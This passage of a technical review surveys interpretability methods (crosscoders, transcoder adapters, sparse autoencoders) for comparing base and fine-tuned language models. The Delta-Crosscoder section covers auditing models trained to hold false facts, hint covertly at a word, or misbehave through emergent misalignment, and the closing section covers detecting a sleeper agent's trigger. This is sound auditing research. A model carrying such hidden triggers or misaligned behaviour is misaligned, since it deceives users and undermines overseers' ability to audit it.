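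The labels are also loose. A feature counts as exclusive to the dense model if it scores above 0.7 on the formula that divides by the larger norm, but at 0.7 its norm in the mixture is still 60% of its norm in the dense model. The scores did not form three separate clusters, so moving the cut-offs would change the counts.

### Finding a narrow change

Narrow fine-tuning teaches a model one specific thing, such as a false fact. An ordinary crosscoder has trouble finding the change because it is rare and small. Suppose a shared feature contributes a vector of length 1 to each model's reconstruction, while fine-tuning adds a vector of length 0.2 to one model. Representing the first removes a squared error of 2, and representing the second removes 0.04. Even when both are active, representing the shared feature removes 50 times as much error, which makes BatchTopK's bias toward shared features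 far stronger. Dedicated features did not solve the problem. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tried them on base and fine-tuned models, they found matching features in the two models' dedicated sets.

*Delta-Crosscoder* makes three changes to training. The first is an extra loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

delta loss = ‖(a_ft − a_base) − (D_ft − D_base) f‖²

The sum includes only non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The delta loss has a weight of 0.005 because larger values made reconstruction worse.

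In the earlier example, the base activation is (8, 1) and the fine-tuned activation is (8, 3). A shared feature can supply the 8 in both. A non-shared feature with activation 2 and decoder directions (0, 0.5) and (0, 1.5) adds (0, 1) to the base reconstruction and (0, 3) to the fine-tuned one, so it predicts the difference exactly. Unlike a difference SAE, it also shows that the concept's strength rose from 1 to 3.

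The second change allows more shared features than non-shared ones to be active on each token, so that the two groups don't compete. The third adds text on which the models are likely to differ. The base model answers 100,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the answers. This text makes up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

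*Delta-Crosscoder* tests the method on ten models with known changes. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and another had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The other six had trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, which made them behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

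For each model, the researchers examined the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norms in the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if both steering and the texts that most strongly activated a feature revealed the trained behaviour. The method succeeded with all ten models, designated shared features with six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 400 with four. For k = 200, the paper lists five successes but elsewhere reports four.

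The researchers tested the changes together, so the comparison doesn't show which one matters most. Training also included each model's fine-tuning data where available, and an auditor might not have that data. In two settings, the researchers left it out and found much the same features.

Steering shows that the main features affect behaviour. In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature increased harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Steering the base model with the first feature also made it misbehave, which suggests that fine-tuning had activated something already present in the base model. Results were weakest for the model fine-tuned to express a liking for cats. Its feature had little effect on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general.

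The researchers also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens, in which an AI agent questions the model repeatedly and refines its guesses. In their own method, a separate language model tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from the crosscoder's top examples and two steered answers. This model scored about as well as the agent's best published results, except on the fine-tuned liking for cats, where the agent did better.

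A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist. To check for this, the researchers applied *Delta-Crosscoder* to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a meaningful effect. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because the difference between identical models is always zero. It also doesn't address the objection to dedicated features, because the non-shared features here have decoders in both models, and these can end up equal.

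### Tool use and a single feature

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues compared the ordinary and dedicated designs more systematically in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026). They studied Qwen2.5 3B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools, such as a function that splits a list. They trained 12 ordinary and 36 dedicated crosscoders with different settings and measured how often the models called a suitable tool.

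They first replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction. The trained model's success rate rose from 19% to an average of 50%, and the base model's rose from 0% to 7%. A faithful reconstruction should leave behaviour unchanged, so the crosscoders were altering the activations in ways that encouraged tool use. This may be because half of the crosscoders' training examples came from tool-use data. The shared features were computed from both models' activations during training, so they could also carry information about tools into the base model's reconstruction.

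| | Ordinary | Dedicated |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in the trained model | 32.9 points | 30.5 points |
| Average gain in the base model | 8.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Best gain from steering one feature | 47.5 points | 65 points |
| Best gain from steering any number of features | 70 points, with 33 features | 65 points, with one feature |

Dedicated features should keep the trained model's ability out of the base model, and the difference in the second row is in that direction. But it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), since a gap at least this large would appear about 12% of the time if the two designs had the same true average. With only 12 ordinary crosscoders, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The test also compared the designs only on the gain in the base model.

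The steering results come from one crosscoder of each kind. The two reached similar maximum gains, but the dedicated one needed only one feature instead of 33, which makes it easier to inspect and control. Shportko and colleagues tested many combinations of settings on the same 40 prompts, chose the best, and did not retest them on new prompts, so the maximum gains are probably somewhat overestimated.

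Steering can raise the score without improving the answer. In the paper's main example, the prompt lists several tools but contains no clear request, and the model sensibly asks what the user wants. After steering, it invents a user who wants to split a list and calls the tool for that. The scoring counts this as a success. The strongest features mostly respond to the formatting of tool calls, so steering may make the model produce a call whether or not one is needed.

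### Modelling the change in computation

Crosscoders show how activations differ at a site, but not which layer caused the difference. If fine-tuning changes layer 3, activations at layer 14 may differ too, even if layers 4 to 14 are unchanged. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models the changes in the layers themselves.

At each layer, they replace the fine-tuned model's MLP with the base model's MLP plus a small sparse network, the adapter:

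new output = MLP_base(x) + T(x)

The adapter T has an encoder, a ReLU and a decoder, like a transcoder, but it only needs to output the difference that fine-tuning made to the MLP's output. If the base MLP gives (1, 0) for an input and the fine-tuned one gives (1, 0.2), the adapter should give (0, 0.2). If a layer's input changes but the layer still responds to it as the base MLP would, the adapter can stay inactive. Training adjusts only the adapters, to match the fine-tuned model's activations and predictions with few active features.

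Hu and colleagues tested this on two pairs of base and reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The adapters for the 7-billion-parameter pair used 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. The table shows how often the most likely next token differed between the reasoning model and different versions of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Disagreement |
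|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| The same, with the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| The same, with its MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The adapters are accurate enough for the model to write thousands of tokens coherently, so researchers can remove features and test the effect on whole answers instead of single predictions. The 32-billion-parameter model with adapters nearly matched the reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics and science tests.

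A language model sorted the features of one adapter by subject. About 48% concerned general language, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 9% concerned habits typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt. Removing the reasoning features mainly shortened the answers, while removing the other features had a larger effect on accuracy relative to length.

Hu and colleagues then studied why the model so often writes "wait". In one example, it correctly works out that the answer is 70 and then writes "Wait". They traced the "Wait" to features that promote hesitation words and features that respond to the prompt's formatting. The number 70 did not contribute meaningfully, and no adapter feature seemed to be checking the answer. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to write "wait" automatically, though the base model's own layers might still do some checking.

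These two groups contain 5,623 features, about 2.5% of the total. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Accuracy held steady on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest. Suppressing the same features in the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, but accuracy fell slightly more. This is stronger evidence than a high decoder norm because it links specific changes from fine-tuning to whole answers.

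Every adapter feature describes a change by design, so the method doesn't need decoder norms or reserved sets to identify changes. But the change may not be important. An adapter feature can represent a new computation, or an old one whose output now points in a slightly different direction, and the method cannot distinguish the two. Like any transcoder, an adapter may also compute the right output differently from the real network.

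Unlike crosscoders, adapters work only for a model and its fine-tuned version, and they do not explain changes to attention. The full training method also takes about two and a half times as much computation as training a crosscoder with the same number of features at every layer.

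## Tests of what crosscoder features depend on and whether they recur, 2026

A decoder norm shows where a feature writes, but not which sites the feature reads or whether a second training run would find it again. Researchers examined both questions in 2026, mainly with crosscoders and SAEs trained on the layers of one model.

### Two measures of how many layers a feature uses

In their 2024 experiments, Lindsey and colleagues found that many features keep a substantial decoder norm across most of a network. In *fmxcoders* (May 2026), Demou, Koromilas and colleagues tested whether such features also draw on many layers. They compared two measures. Norm coherence uses the decoder:

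norm coherence = Σₗ ‖dₗ‖ / maxₗ ‖dₗ‖

Functional coherence uses the encoder. The researchers set one layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input, leave the other layers in place, and record the relative change in the feature's activation f:

Sₗ = average of |f − f₋ₗ| / f

functional coherence = Σₗ Sₗ / maxₗ Sₗ

Here f₋ₗ is the feature's activation without layer l. Both measures equal 1 if a single layer accounts for everything, and equal the number of layers if all layers contribute equally.

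Suppose a crosscoder covers four layers, and one of its features has an activation of 10 on every token where it fires.

| Layer | Decoder norm | Contribution to the activation | Activation without this layer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The norm coherence is 3.6/1.0 = 3.6, close to the maximum of 4. The functional coherence is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. The feature writes to all four layers almost equally, but layer 5 supplies most of its activation.

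The published formula for functional coherence averages over all inputs and adds 10⁻⁸ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If removing a layer raises a feature's activation on a token from 0 to 1, that token contributes a value of 100 million to the average. The measure therefore makes sense only for tokens on which the feature was active before the layer was removed, and the researchers presumably applied it only to those.

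In crosscoders trained on eight neighbouring layers in the middle of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. A feature with a functional coherence of 2 can still depend on all eight layers. If removing one layer changes the activation by 70% and removing any one of the other seven changes it by 10%, functional coherence is (0.7 + 7 × 0.1)/0.7 = 2.

### Shared weights and missing layers

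Demou and colleagues regard the gap between the two measures as a failure of crosscoders and give two reasons for it. The weights for each layer are independent, so nothing encourages a feature to represent the same thing at different layers. The loss depends only on the reconstructions, so a feature can read a single layer without being penalized. They changed both in a design they call an fmxcoder.

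To link the layers, they build the weights from shared parts. In the simpler of their two versions, the encoder weight for position j of the activation, feature i and layer l is

E(j, i, l) = Σᵣ Wⱼᵣ Uᵢᵣ Vₗᵣ

Each r stands for a building block that combines one direction with one pattern of strengths across layers, and all features share the same blocks. If a block has the direction (1, 0) and the layer pattern (1, 0.5), a feature that uses it at strength 2 reads along (2, 0) at the first layer and (1, 0) at the second. The main version, the tensor ring, replaces the three numbers in each product with small matrices, so a layer pattern can work differently for different features. The decoder has the same structure with its own building blocks.

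This is a low-rank factorisation, which normally saves parameters, but the researchers chose its size to match an ordinary crosscoder. For Pythia-410M, each feature has 302 × 27 = 8,154 encoder parameters of its own in the tensor ring, compared with 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 in an ordinary crosscoder. The factorisation therefore probably restricts what one feature can represent only mildly, and much of the benefit may come from how the shared parts change training. Cutting the number of parameters to an eighth more than doubled the tensor ring's reconstruction error, but raised the simpler version's error by only about 40%.

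The other change is random layer masking. For each training token, the encoder receives zeros in place of each layer's activation with probability p, usually 5%. With eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer masked, but the decoder must still reconstruct all eight.

Suppose a feature removes a squared error of 1 at every layer. If it reads only one layer, it disappears whenever that layer is missing, which adds 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to the average error. If it reads all eight equally, a missing layer weakens it by an eighth, and the average error rises by about 0.07. Masking therefore favors features that spread their reading over several layers.

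Functional coherence stayed near 2 with shared weights alone and with masking alone, but roughly doubled when the researchers combined them. The increase shows that masking worked as intended. It is weaker evidence that the features are better, because masking trains features to tolerate a missing layer and functional coherence measures how they respond to one.

### Results on four models

Demou and colleagues trained each design with 16,384 features and BatchTopK on eight middle layers of four models. Shared weights reduced the ordinary crosscoder's reconstruction error by roughly a quarter to a half. On Gemma 2 2B, the error was still higher than with single-layer SAEs, at about 2.0 compared with 1.6.

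They also tested how well single features identify known categories. For each of six tasks, such as classifying news stories by topic or biographies by occupation, they chose the feature that best separated the classes on training examples and scored it on new ones. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Model | Single-layer SAE | Ordinary crosscoder | Shared weights | Shared weights and masking |
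|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

On the three larger models, the ordinary crosscoder scored 13 to 18 points below the SAEs. On GPT-2 Small it scored slightly above them, although the paper's summary describes ordinary crosscoders as falling short of the SAE baseline. Its lead came from one task, based on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, where the crosscoder scored 85.0 and the SAE 67.4. The crosscoder averaged about one point lower than the SAE on the other five tasks.

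The chosen fmxcoder features also had larger differences in activation between the classes, often by a factor of ten or more. This is weak evidence of their quality, because the researchers did not fix the lengths of the decoder directions, so the scale of the activations is arbitrary.

Finally, GPT-4o-mini used the texts that activated each feature most strongly to classify whether the feature represented a shared meaning, such as US states and cities, or a surface pattern, such as digits or closing brackets. Many features fit neither category.

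| Model | Meaning: ordinary crosscoder | Meaning: fmxcoder | Surface: ordinary crosscoder | Surface: fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

The fmxcoders, used here with masking, found 3 to 13 times as many features with a shared meaning. Features that track surface patterns still outnumbered these in every model. A small, inexpensive model judged the features, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not always distinguish the two kinds reliably.

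The researchers trained each variant only once per model. Differences of 20 or 30 points are unlikely to be chance, but smaller ones could be. For instance, the tensor ring beat the simpler factorisation on three models but lost to it on Pythia-410M, and that reversal could be chance.

### Reading one layer while being present in many

The probing scores also cast doubt on functional coherence as an explanation. On Pythia-410M, shared weights alone left functional coherence at about 2, the same as in an ordinary crosscoder, yet raised the F1 score from 47.4 to 74.3. Adding masking doubled functional coherence and lowered the score to 68.1. Reading more layers therefore doesn't explain why these features are better at identifying categories. The comparison of meanings and surface patterns can't test this explanation, because it includes no fmxcoder without masking.

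A feature can also read one layer and still represent something present in many. Suppose a network detects French at layer 1 and the residual stream carries the signal unchanged, at strength 2, through seven more layers. One crosscoder feature might read only layer 1, while another might take an eighth of its activation from each of the eight layers. Both would have an activation of 2 on every French text and reconstruct all eight layers perfectly, but the first would have a functional coherence of 1 and the second 8.

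In weakly causal crosscoders, each feature reads a single layer by design, so functional coherence is always 1, however long the concept persists. Barez and colleagues describe a looser causal design in which features can read the current layer and all earlier ones, but a feature still does not need to read a later layer that only repeats the signal.

Norm coherence describes where a feature helps with reconstruction, while functional coherence describes where the crosscoder gets its information. If a feature's norms are spread across many layers but its functional coherence is low, the crosscoder isn't combining evidence from all those layers. The concept could still be present in the layers the crosscoder doesn't rely on. A researcher could check by training a classifier on each layer's activations to predict when the feature fires, as Ge and colleagues did for training checkpoints.

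This may also explain the link between functional coherence and meaning. In the examples from Gemma 2 2B, features for verbs of advocacy, negative emotions and supernatural beings had functional coherence near 7, while features for digits and brackets were at 1.0. A digit is easy to recognise from any one layer, so reading more layers doesn't help. A broad concept may be harder to detect, in which case combining several noisy layers helps.

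### The most important features may not recur

A feature that appears in one training run but not the next may reflect the dictionary more than the model. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. They counted a feature as shared between two runs if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the other run. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, which requires features to pair one to one and their encoder weights to match too. One-to-one pairing made almost no difference when Delisle and Tan tried it on the top features in GPT-2.

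Features were ranked by how much worse the language model's predictions became when each was removed from the reconstruction. In many models the highest-ranked features recurred least, although their importance to the model might suggest that they would recur most reliably.

The cause is a small number of enormous values in the activations of certain tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations draw the attention of later layers to those tokens. They also stretch the data along one direction. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which activations vary most. It accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied. The table shows how many of the 50 most important features recurred in five of these models. The last column shows the results when the researchers kept PC1 out of the SAE.

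| Model | Variance along PC1 | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |

### How each run rebuilds the same direction differently

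Suppose PC1 lies along (1, 0, 0) and a token has the activation (100, 0, 0). A single feature with that direction can reconstruct it. So can two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 83.3, because their contributions add up to 100 in the first entry and cancel in the second. Another training run could reconstruct the token equally well with (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Any feature from the first pair has a cosine similarity of 0.36 with any feature from the second, so none of these features would count as shared between the two runs by the 0.7 standard.

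Delisle and Tan proved that infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct such a signal perfectly. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so it doesn't favor any of these dictionaries over the others.

The same example shows why these features look important. Removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the reconstruction leaves (50, −66.7, 0). This halves the PC1 signal and adds an error of 66.7 in a direction where the original activation was zero. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1, this alone caused 88% to 100% of the harm to predictions in four models. The top-ranked features are therefore ones that cancel one another's errors, rather than concepts that the model needs.

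These features make up only about 1% of each dictionary, but they take up much of its capacity on tokens with massive activations. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features active on those tokens helped reconstruct PC1.

The dominant direction also makes reconstructions look better than they are. If PC1 holds 99% of the variance and an SAE explains 99.8% of the total, the missing 0.2% could be a fifth of the variance outside PC1. The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The same problem may affect the crosscoder that Demou and colleagues trained on Pythia-410M, which explained 98.6% of the variance even though its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.87 with the real activations. At that similarity, even a reconstruction of the best possible length misses about 24% of an activation's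 squared length.

### Removing the direction or penalising large activations

In a fix they call bypassing, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The language model still receives the component, but the dictionary no longer has to represent it. This improved reconstruction of everything outside PC1 by 1% to 34%, depending on the model. For an existing dictionary, a researcher can exclude from the ranking any feature that points noticeably along PC1. The next 50 features then recur 77.5% to 96% of the time.

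Bypassing corrects the top of the ranking but barely changes how much of the whole dictionary recurs. Between 44% and 68% of all features still appear in another run.

A small L1 penalty also works. In the example, one feature along PC1 has an activation of 100, while the pairs' activations total 167, so the penalty favours the single feature. Adding the penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and error by less than 1%. This complicates the choice of sparsity rule for crosscoders. Projects such as *Delta-Crosscoder* use BatchTopK to avoid the false exclusive features that the L1 penalty can create. However, Delisle and Tan found that in models with a strongly dominant PC1, the top features of BatchTopK dictionaries recurred less often than the rest. Dictionaries trained with only an L1 penalty shared 95% to 100% of their top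 features.

The effect on earlier crosscoder studies depends on the model, the layer and how the data were prepared. Much of the work on base and chat models used Gemma 2 2B, which is among the least affected. Dropping the first token cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded activations with unusually large norms when they compared Llama with Qwen, which probably protected their results.

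Poor recurrence is a bigger concern for the studies of Pythia's training. Ge and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank features in the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. When Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features the same way in these models, only 15% of the top 50 recurred in the smaller model and 9% in the larger. These figures may not apply to the features Ge and colleagues studied, because they used crosscoders with a different sparsity rule. The two phases of training they described also appeared in models with different starting weights, so these broad trends are better supported than the histories of particular features.

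### The same test on crosscoders

Delisle and Tan repeated the experiment with crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. They ranked features by how much the reconstruction error rose when they removed each one.

| Activations compared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared without PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of layer 12 | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| Layer 12, and a copy with PC1 doubled | 3.7% | 83.0% |
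| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% |
| Layer 12 at training step 71,000 and at the end | 2.7% | 93.0% |

Removing a random direction instead of PC1, or giving each site its own scale, left sharing between 1% and 3%. The usual practice of normalising each site's activations therefore does not fix the low sharing, because it shrinks massive and ordinary activations by the same factor.

For layers 12 and 16, removing PC1 also reduced the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 35% to 27%. The fraction of the whole dictionary that recurred barely changed, from 72.7% to 71.8%, so the jump from about 3% to 93% reflects a change in which features rank highest more than a general gain in stability. Ranking by reconstruction error necessarily favours features that reconstruct the largest part of the activation. The change in ranking still matters because many crosscoder studies examine only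 the top few features.

The pair with PC1 doubled tests whether a difference in scale along the dominant direction can create false exclusive features. The difference created none with a TopK limit or with an L1 penalty using either the summed or the joint norm, as no feature had more than 90% of its decoder norm at one site.

This test is mild because a feature along PC1 should have decoder norms of 1 and 2 in the two copies, which gives the second copy two thirds of the total. PC1 would have to be more than nine times as strong at one site as at the other for a perfectly learned feature to pass the 90% mark.

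Exclusive features appeared between layers 12 and 16, but only with the summed norms. With the weakest penalty, 28% of features were exclusive to one of the layers, and about 2,700 features were active per token. With a penalty ten times as strong, 1% were exclusive and about 63 were active per token. This agrees with what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported about the two penalties. Delisle and Tan ran this test from only one starting point and did not check whether the exclusive features represented real differences between the layers.

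### Why training can settle on the wrong features

The dominant direction is an extreme case of a general difficulty. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders as versions of one problem. They assume that every activation is a sum of concept directions with non-negative strengths, and that concepts are so rare that they almost always occur alone.

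Under these assumptions, the loss is approximately a sum with one term per concept, and it reaches zero when the dictionary reconstructs each concept by itself. If there are more features than concepts, many dictionaries do this, and Tang and colleagues show an example with almost no error in which no feature matches any true concept.

Training can also stop at a dictionary that doesn't reconstruct the concepts. Suppose two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the stronger of two features can be active. The first feature fires on both concepts and has the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5). The second never fires. Each concept leaves a squared error of 0.5, so the total is 1, although one feature per concept would reduce it to zero. With the encoder fixed, (0.5, 0.5) is the best direction for the first feature because it lies halfway between the two concepts. With the decoder fixed,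 changing the encoder doesn't reduce the error either, because the second feature has no useful direction and can't learn one while it is inactive.

Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum, and prove that these points are common. Whenever some encoder can divide the concepts among the features so that at least one feature responds to two or more concepts, there is a partial minimum with that division and a loss above zero. The number of possible spurious minima grows very quickly with the number of concepts. Ten concepts can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and all but one put at least two concepts together.

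The theorem shows that these partial minima exist, but not how often training gets stuck at one. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss, but changing both at once may, and training changes both at every step. Restarting dead features can also move a dictionary away from such a point. When Tang and colleagues did this while training an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower.

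The theory also covers feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to one special case. For example, a feature for dogs might fire on every breed except the border collie, which has its own feature. Tang and colleagues prove that if an encoder can produce a feature for the whole group, it can also produce one that leaves out some member. Two training runs could then leave out different breeds, so their "dog" features would fire on different texts.

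One test used artificial activations with 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, and dictionaries of 16,000 features. A crosscoder recovered 56.4% of the concepts with a similarity above 0.95, compared with 84.9% for a TopK SAE and 23.6% for a transcoder. Forcing some features to match known concepts during training raised the crosscoder's score on the other concepts only slightly, to 57.7%.

These numbers illustrate the problem but don't test the theorems directly. The proofs require each concept to be active at most 0.1% of the time, but here each was active 1% of the time, so about ten occurred together in a typical example. The score also compares concepts with encoder weights. In superposition, the best encoder weights for a concept can differ from its direction because they must also screen out overlapping concepts.

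### Features that act on the same neuron

Even if a feature recurs in every run, its effect on the next layer may depend on which other features are active. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this dependence with compact proofs.

One way to prove how well a model performs on a dataset is to run it on every example. A compact proof uses knowledge of how the model works to guarantee a bound on its performance with less computation. Better understanding gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. In principle, a crosscoder that covers every layer could supply that knowledge. If each feature acted independently, a proof could calculate each one's effect separately and add the results.

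MLPs break this independence. Suppose feature A contributes 3 to the input of a neuron and feature B contributes −2. The neuron applies a ReLU to the sum, so its output is 1. Applying the ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 for A and 0 for B, for a total of 3. This total is too high by 2 because B changes A's effect on the output.

The researchers approximate each neuron by its dominant feature, the one with the largest contribution to its input, and treat the contributions of the others as interactions. For neuron k and another feature j, the interaction is proportional to

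‖oₖ‖ × |fⱼ (wₖ · dⱼ)|

where wₖ and oₖ are the neuron's input and output weights, dⱼ is the feature's decoder direction before the MLP, and fⱼ is its activation. If oₖ has length 0.5, the interaction of B with A is 0.5 × 2 = 1. This equals the error in the MLP's output from ignoring B.

The measure is an upper limit, so it can overstate the interaction. If B contributed +2 instead, the two features would add up to 5, but the formula would still give 1. If A and B contributed −3 and −2, the neuron would stay at zero with or without B, and the formula would again give 1. The formula measures how much a description with one feature per neuron leaves out, including ordinary addition. To check the measure, the researchers used Shapley–Taylor indices, a slower method that separates the effect of single features from that of pairs. Removing features according to either measure had broadly similar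 effects.

They trained BatchTopK crosscoders with 1,536 features on 17 places in TinyStories Instruct 33M, the small story-writing model. On average, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron. Most of a typical neuron's input comes from other features, so a list of active features falls far short of explaining what the layer computes.

Adding the interactions to the training loss as a penalty raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising the share to 80% increased the error by about 20%. In the middle layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's benefit, measured by the model's predictions, with a moderate penalty and 10% without one. The dominant feature can differ for every neuron and token, so this does not mean that one feature explains the whole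 layer. Stronger penalties made the full reconstruction much worse and halved its benefit in that layer.

The penalty did not make the features harder to interpret. Descriptions written by GPT-4o predicted where features would fire about equally well with and without it.

Interactions also show which features work together. The researchers sorted the 1,536 features into 73 groups by the strength of their interactions. Given a few members of a group, GPT-4o identified another member among five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. By contrast, the features whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity were mostly near-duplicates that fired on the same tokens.

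In a sleeper agent based on the same small model, the trigger and some tokens of the hateful reply had stronger interactions than most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger, so interactions might help detect hidden behaviour that nobody has an example of. But interactions could also be stronger on unfamiliar text because the crosscoder describes it badly. The researchers present the result only as an initial finding.

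The proofs do not yet work for a whole model. The researchers obtained a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but errors grow from layer to layer until the bound guarantees nothing. They have explicit interaction formulas only for MLPs and would need equivalents for attention and normalisation to cover the rest of the network.
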